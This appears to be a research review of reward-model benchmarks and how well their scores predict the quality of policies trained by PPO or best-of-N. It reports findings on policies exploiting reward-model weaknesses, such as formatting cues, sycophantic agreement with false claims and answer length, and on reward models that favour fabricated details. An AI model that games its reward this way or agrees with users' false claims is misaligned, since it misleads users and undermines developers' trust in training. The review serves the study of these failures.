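Accuracy on the human votes predicted the policies' popularity best, with a correlation of 0.77. But with only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared dozens of combinations of metric and topic with the same nine results, so the strongest correlation probably overstates how well the benchmark would predict new results.

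The policies' Arena scores were also close together, ranging from 1172 to 1216, which means the best policy would beat the worst about 56% of the time. Five policies scored higher than the untrained model's 1178, and the other four scored slightly lower, within the margin of error. The size of the reward model did not predict the policy's score, since the largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

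Scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with the policies' popularity. This is weak evidence against the benchmark, because the researchers had picked reward models that already did well on it, which left little variation in the scores.

The benchmark and the outcome both used votes from Chatbot Arena, so a reward model that favored length or formatting, as Arena voters did, could do well on both. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the policies' scores for style, their correlations with the human-vote metrics fell slightly, while those with the metrics based on checkable answers did not change. Shared style preferences may therefore explain some of the benchmark's ability to predict the outcome.

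The same study found that a reward model's scores in its worst categories predicted the trained policy's performance better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. It suggests that a policy can exploit any domain in which its reward model is weak. If so, an average score leaves out some of the most useful information in a benchmark.

### Selection is easier to forecast than training

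RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. The benchmark covers factuality, math, safety, following precise instructions, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers.

Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned model, write 16 answers to each test prompt, and each reward model picked one. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. This correlation is well supported, although many of the reward models were variants that the team had trained itself, so they were less independent than 113 separately developed models would be.

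PPO from the same starting model gave different results. The benchmark identified poor reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. The starting model averaged 54.1 on the nine tests, and most of these policies averaged near 60, about the same as a model trained with DPO on the same preference data.

PPO results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy didn't match. Reward models built on Llama Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu policy, even though they had some of the highest benchmark scores. Reward models whose training prompts differed from those used in PPO also did worse. Using a different base model still hurt results when Malik and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, and other benchmarks didn't predict this effect either. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their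 own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

Wen, Lou and colleagues also found that accuracy predicted best-of-N results better than PPO results. One likely reason is that PPO moves the policy toward new responses, which the benchmark may not cover. The most informative test pairs for PPO were those whose winner ranked near the top of all the responses, which fits the earlier point that the effect of strong optimization pressure depends on the highest scores. The correlation between accuracy and PPO results also weakened as the researchers rewrote more of the benchmark's prompts.

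Wen, Lou and colleagues report a finding that complicates the advice to inspect a reward model on the base policy's own responses. Compared with the original RewardBench responses, the base policy's responses gave a slightly higher rank correlation for PPO (0.65 against 0.61) but a lower one for best-of-N (0.64 against 0.75). However, they made their reward models differ by adding random noise to the labels. This doesn't produce a systematic preference for length or flattery, so the experiment can't show where developers should look for one.

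These results are about quality, but they are consistent with the proof by Lamparth and colleagues that scores on a fixed set of responses can't certify a corrected reward model.

### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that gives the better answer 0.51 and the worse one 0.50 is as accurate as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1, but it pushes the policy much less. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance

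$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]$$

which is large when the reward model clearly separates the responses that the policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the average variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance falls to a thousandth of its original value, this minimum time becomes ten times as long.

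To test the theory, the researchers used ArmoRM as the true reward and trained five reward models on its judgments, varying the share of training responses that came from the policy itself. They made a sixth reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate. With all rewards on a common scale, its variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others.

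A policy built on Pythia-2.8B improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. After one epoch of training, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Accuracy alone had negative correlations with the gain, but Razin and colleagues point out that these are partly an artifact of including the sixth reward model.

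Variance shows how hard a reward model pushes, not whether it pushes toward better answers. When the researchers trained several policies with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised its own reward the most, but the true reward rose less because the reward model was inaccurate. A reward model could also have high variance because it gives a large bonus for bold text. The best of the four depended on the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's likely responses well and another's badly. (Low variance should slow GRPO down less, because GRPO rescales the rewards.)

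*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) adds that reward errors differ in how much harm they do. Errors on responses the policy almost never writes have little effect, as the covariance formula predicts for rare traits. Some errors help. If a mediocre answer is more common than an excellent one, policy gradient training can drift toward the mediocre answer and get stuck there. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score prevents this.

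Accuracy measures that weight each mistake by its likely harm usually predicted policy performance better than ordinary accuracy did for Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, but the correlations were still sometimes weak.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Ordinary accuracy measures whether a reward model makes the correct choice, regardless of its reasons. Lai and colleagues also tried to check the reasons, using generative reward models, which write an explanation before giving a verdict.

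The reward models Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had almost the same accuracy. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written comments, they scored 74.1% and 74.7%, and their scores on RewardBench 2 and PPE were also within a point of each other. When Qwen3-8B was trained with PPO against each one, the reward rose in both cases, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and deteriorated with RRM-32B.

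For each correct choice, Gemini 3 Pro judged whether the model's explanation contained the decisive reason given in a reference explanation. In the paper's example of a failure, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model picks the better reply for its bulleted list rather than its sympathy. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices failed this test, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs in which both the choice and the explanation are right.

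Lai and colleagues report that accuracy on HelpSteer3 has a correlation of 0.366 with policy quality, and fidelity has a correlation of 0.947. They don't state how many reward models this covers, but their published scores reproduce the correlations if the models are RRM-32B and the original and retrained versions of two Qwen models, seven in total. The table shows the correlations without RRM-32B.

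| | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, seven reward models | 0.366 | 0.382 | 0.220 |
| Accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity, seven reward models | 0.947 | 0.924 | 0.963 |
| Fidelity, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Most of the contrast between accuracy and fidelity comes from a single reward model, RRM-32B. Its failure is still important, because a developer would want to know about it in advance and couldn't have predicted it from accuracy. But one case can't establish how often fidelity would predict such failures. Two of the other six reward models were also trained to produce explanations that match the references, which tends to raise their fidelity scores and may have improved their policies for other reasons.

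At least one of the remaining reward models is an exception. Retraining Qwen3-14B to predict only the labels lowered its fidelity on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, but its policy's average rose slightly, from 59.1 to 59.4.

A generative reward model's explanation may also not give the real reason for its choice. The model could pick a reply because it contains a list, then justify the choice by praising the reply's sympathy, and the fidelity score would count that explanation as sound. Lai and colleagues infer that policies learn to exploit the cues behind unsound explanations, but they measure average test performance, which doesn't show which cues a policy used.

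### Equal accuracy, different habits

Predicting a policy's overall quality is different from predicting whether it will have a particular habit. Suppose a benchmark has 100 pairs of answers, and in 20 of them the worse answer agrees with a user's false claim. Reward models A and B are both 80% accurate, but they get different pairs wrong.

| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 20 agreement pairs | 4 | 16 |
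| Errors on the other 80 pairs | 16 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Average reward gap for agreement | −1 | +1 |
| Policy's agreement with false claims, before and after training | 30% → 14% | 30% → 54% |

The last row assumes that β is 1 and that the scores have the same spread among agreeing answers as among corrections. Policy B agrees with false claims almost four times as often as policy A. But reward model B ranks 95% of the other pairs correctly, compared with 80% for A, so policy B could easily have the higher average on tests of math, coding and general knowledge.

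Real reward models show similar differences. Skywork-Qwen-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B were almost equally accurate on the grade-school math problems in *One Bias After Another*. But on a multiple-choice version of such problems, Skywork-Qwen-8B switched away from a correct choice after a user's wrong suggestion 25.2% of the time, compared with 75.6% for AllenAI-Llama-8B and 86.9% for the older DeBERTa.

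A reward model can score high in the relevant benchmark category and still have a bias. Skywork-V2-8B strongly favored invented details about events that never happened, yet it leads the RewardBench 2 results with an average of 84.1% and scores 84.6% on factuality. Its preference for fabrication appeared in a narrow kind of prompt, which a broad factuality test may hardly cover.

A benchmark designed for one kind of preference can better predict how well trained policies satisfy it. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of answers, written by a language model, that either meet or violate criteria a particular user cared about. When the researchers judged policies by similar personal criteria, its scores correlated more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than those of earlier personalization benchmarks did. Skywork-V2-8B scored lower than the older InternLM2-7B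 in two of the three subject areas.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists another specialized benchmark, Long-form RewardBench, which tests how sensitive reward models are to response length. Its scores could be used to forecast whether trained policies will write longer answers, but researchers would still have to compare the scores with the lengths of those policies' answers.

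### The comparison that is still missing

No published study appears to have measured a bias in several reward models and correlated its size with the bias of the resulting policies. In their best-of-N test of sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues sorted the prompts, rather than the reward models, by reward gap.

The closest existing evidence comes from the eleven PPO policies that Singhal and colleagues trained in their study of length. The higher the correlation between a reward model's scores and answer length, the more the policy's answers tended to lengthen during training. The correlation between that reward-model measure and the ratio of answer length after training to length before is about 0.72, or about 0.50 without the only reward model that favored shorter answers. Both figures are rough because the policies came from three datasets with different starting lengths.

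A proper test would start from one base policy and use the same training settings for every reward model. Researchers would measure the reward gap for a trait on the base policy's own responses before training, then measure how much the trait's frequency changed afterward. If the observed correlation between the gap and the change were 0.7, they would need about 23 reward models to rule out a true correlation below 0.4. None of the training experiments in the table used that many.

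Researchers would also need to track several traits at once, because a reward model's length bias might help predict its policy's sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which optimizing a policy to exploit either length bias or sycophancy alone also increased the other.

An easier first test could use Frick and colleagues' nine policies. The style adjustment relied on measurements of length and formatting in the policies' answers, so those data should already exist. The test would also require measuring how strongly each of the nine reward models favors the same features in the original Llama model's responses.
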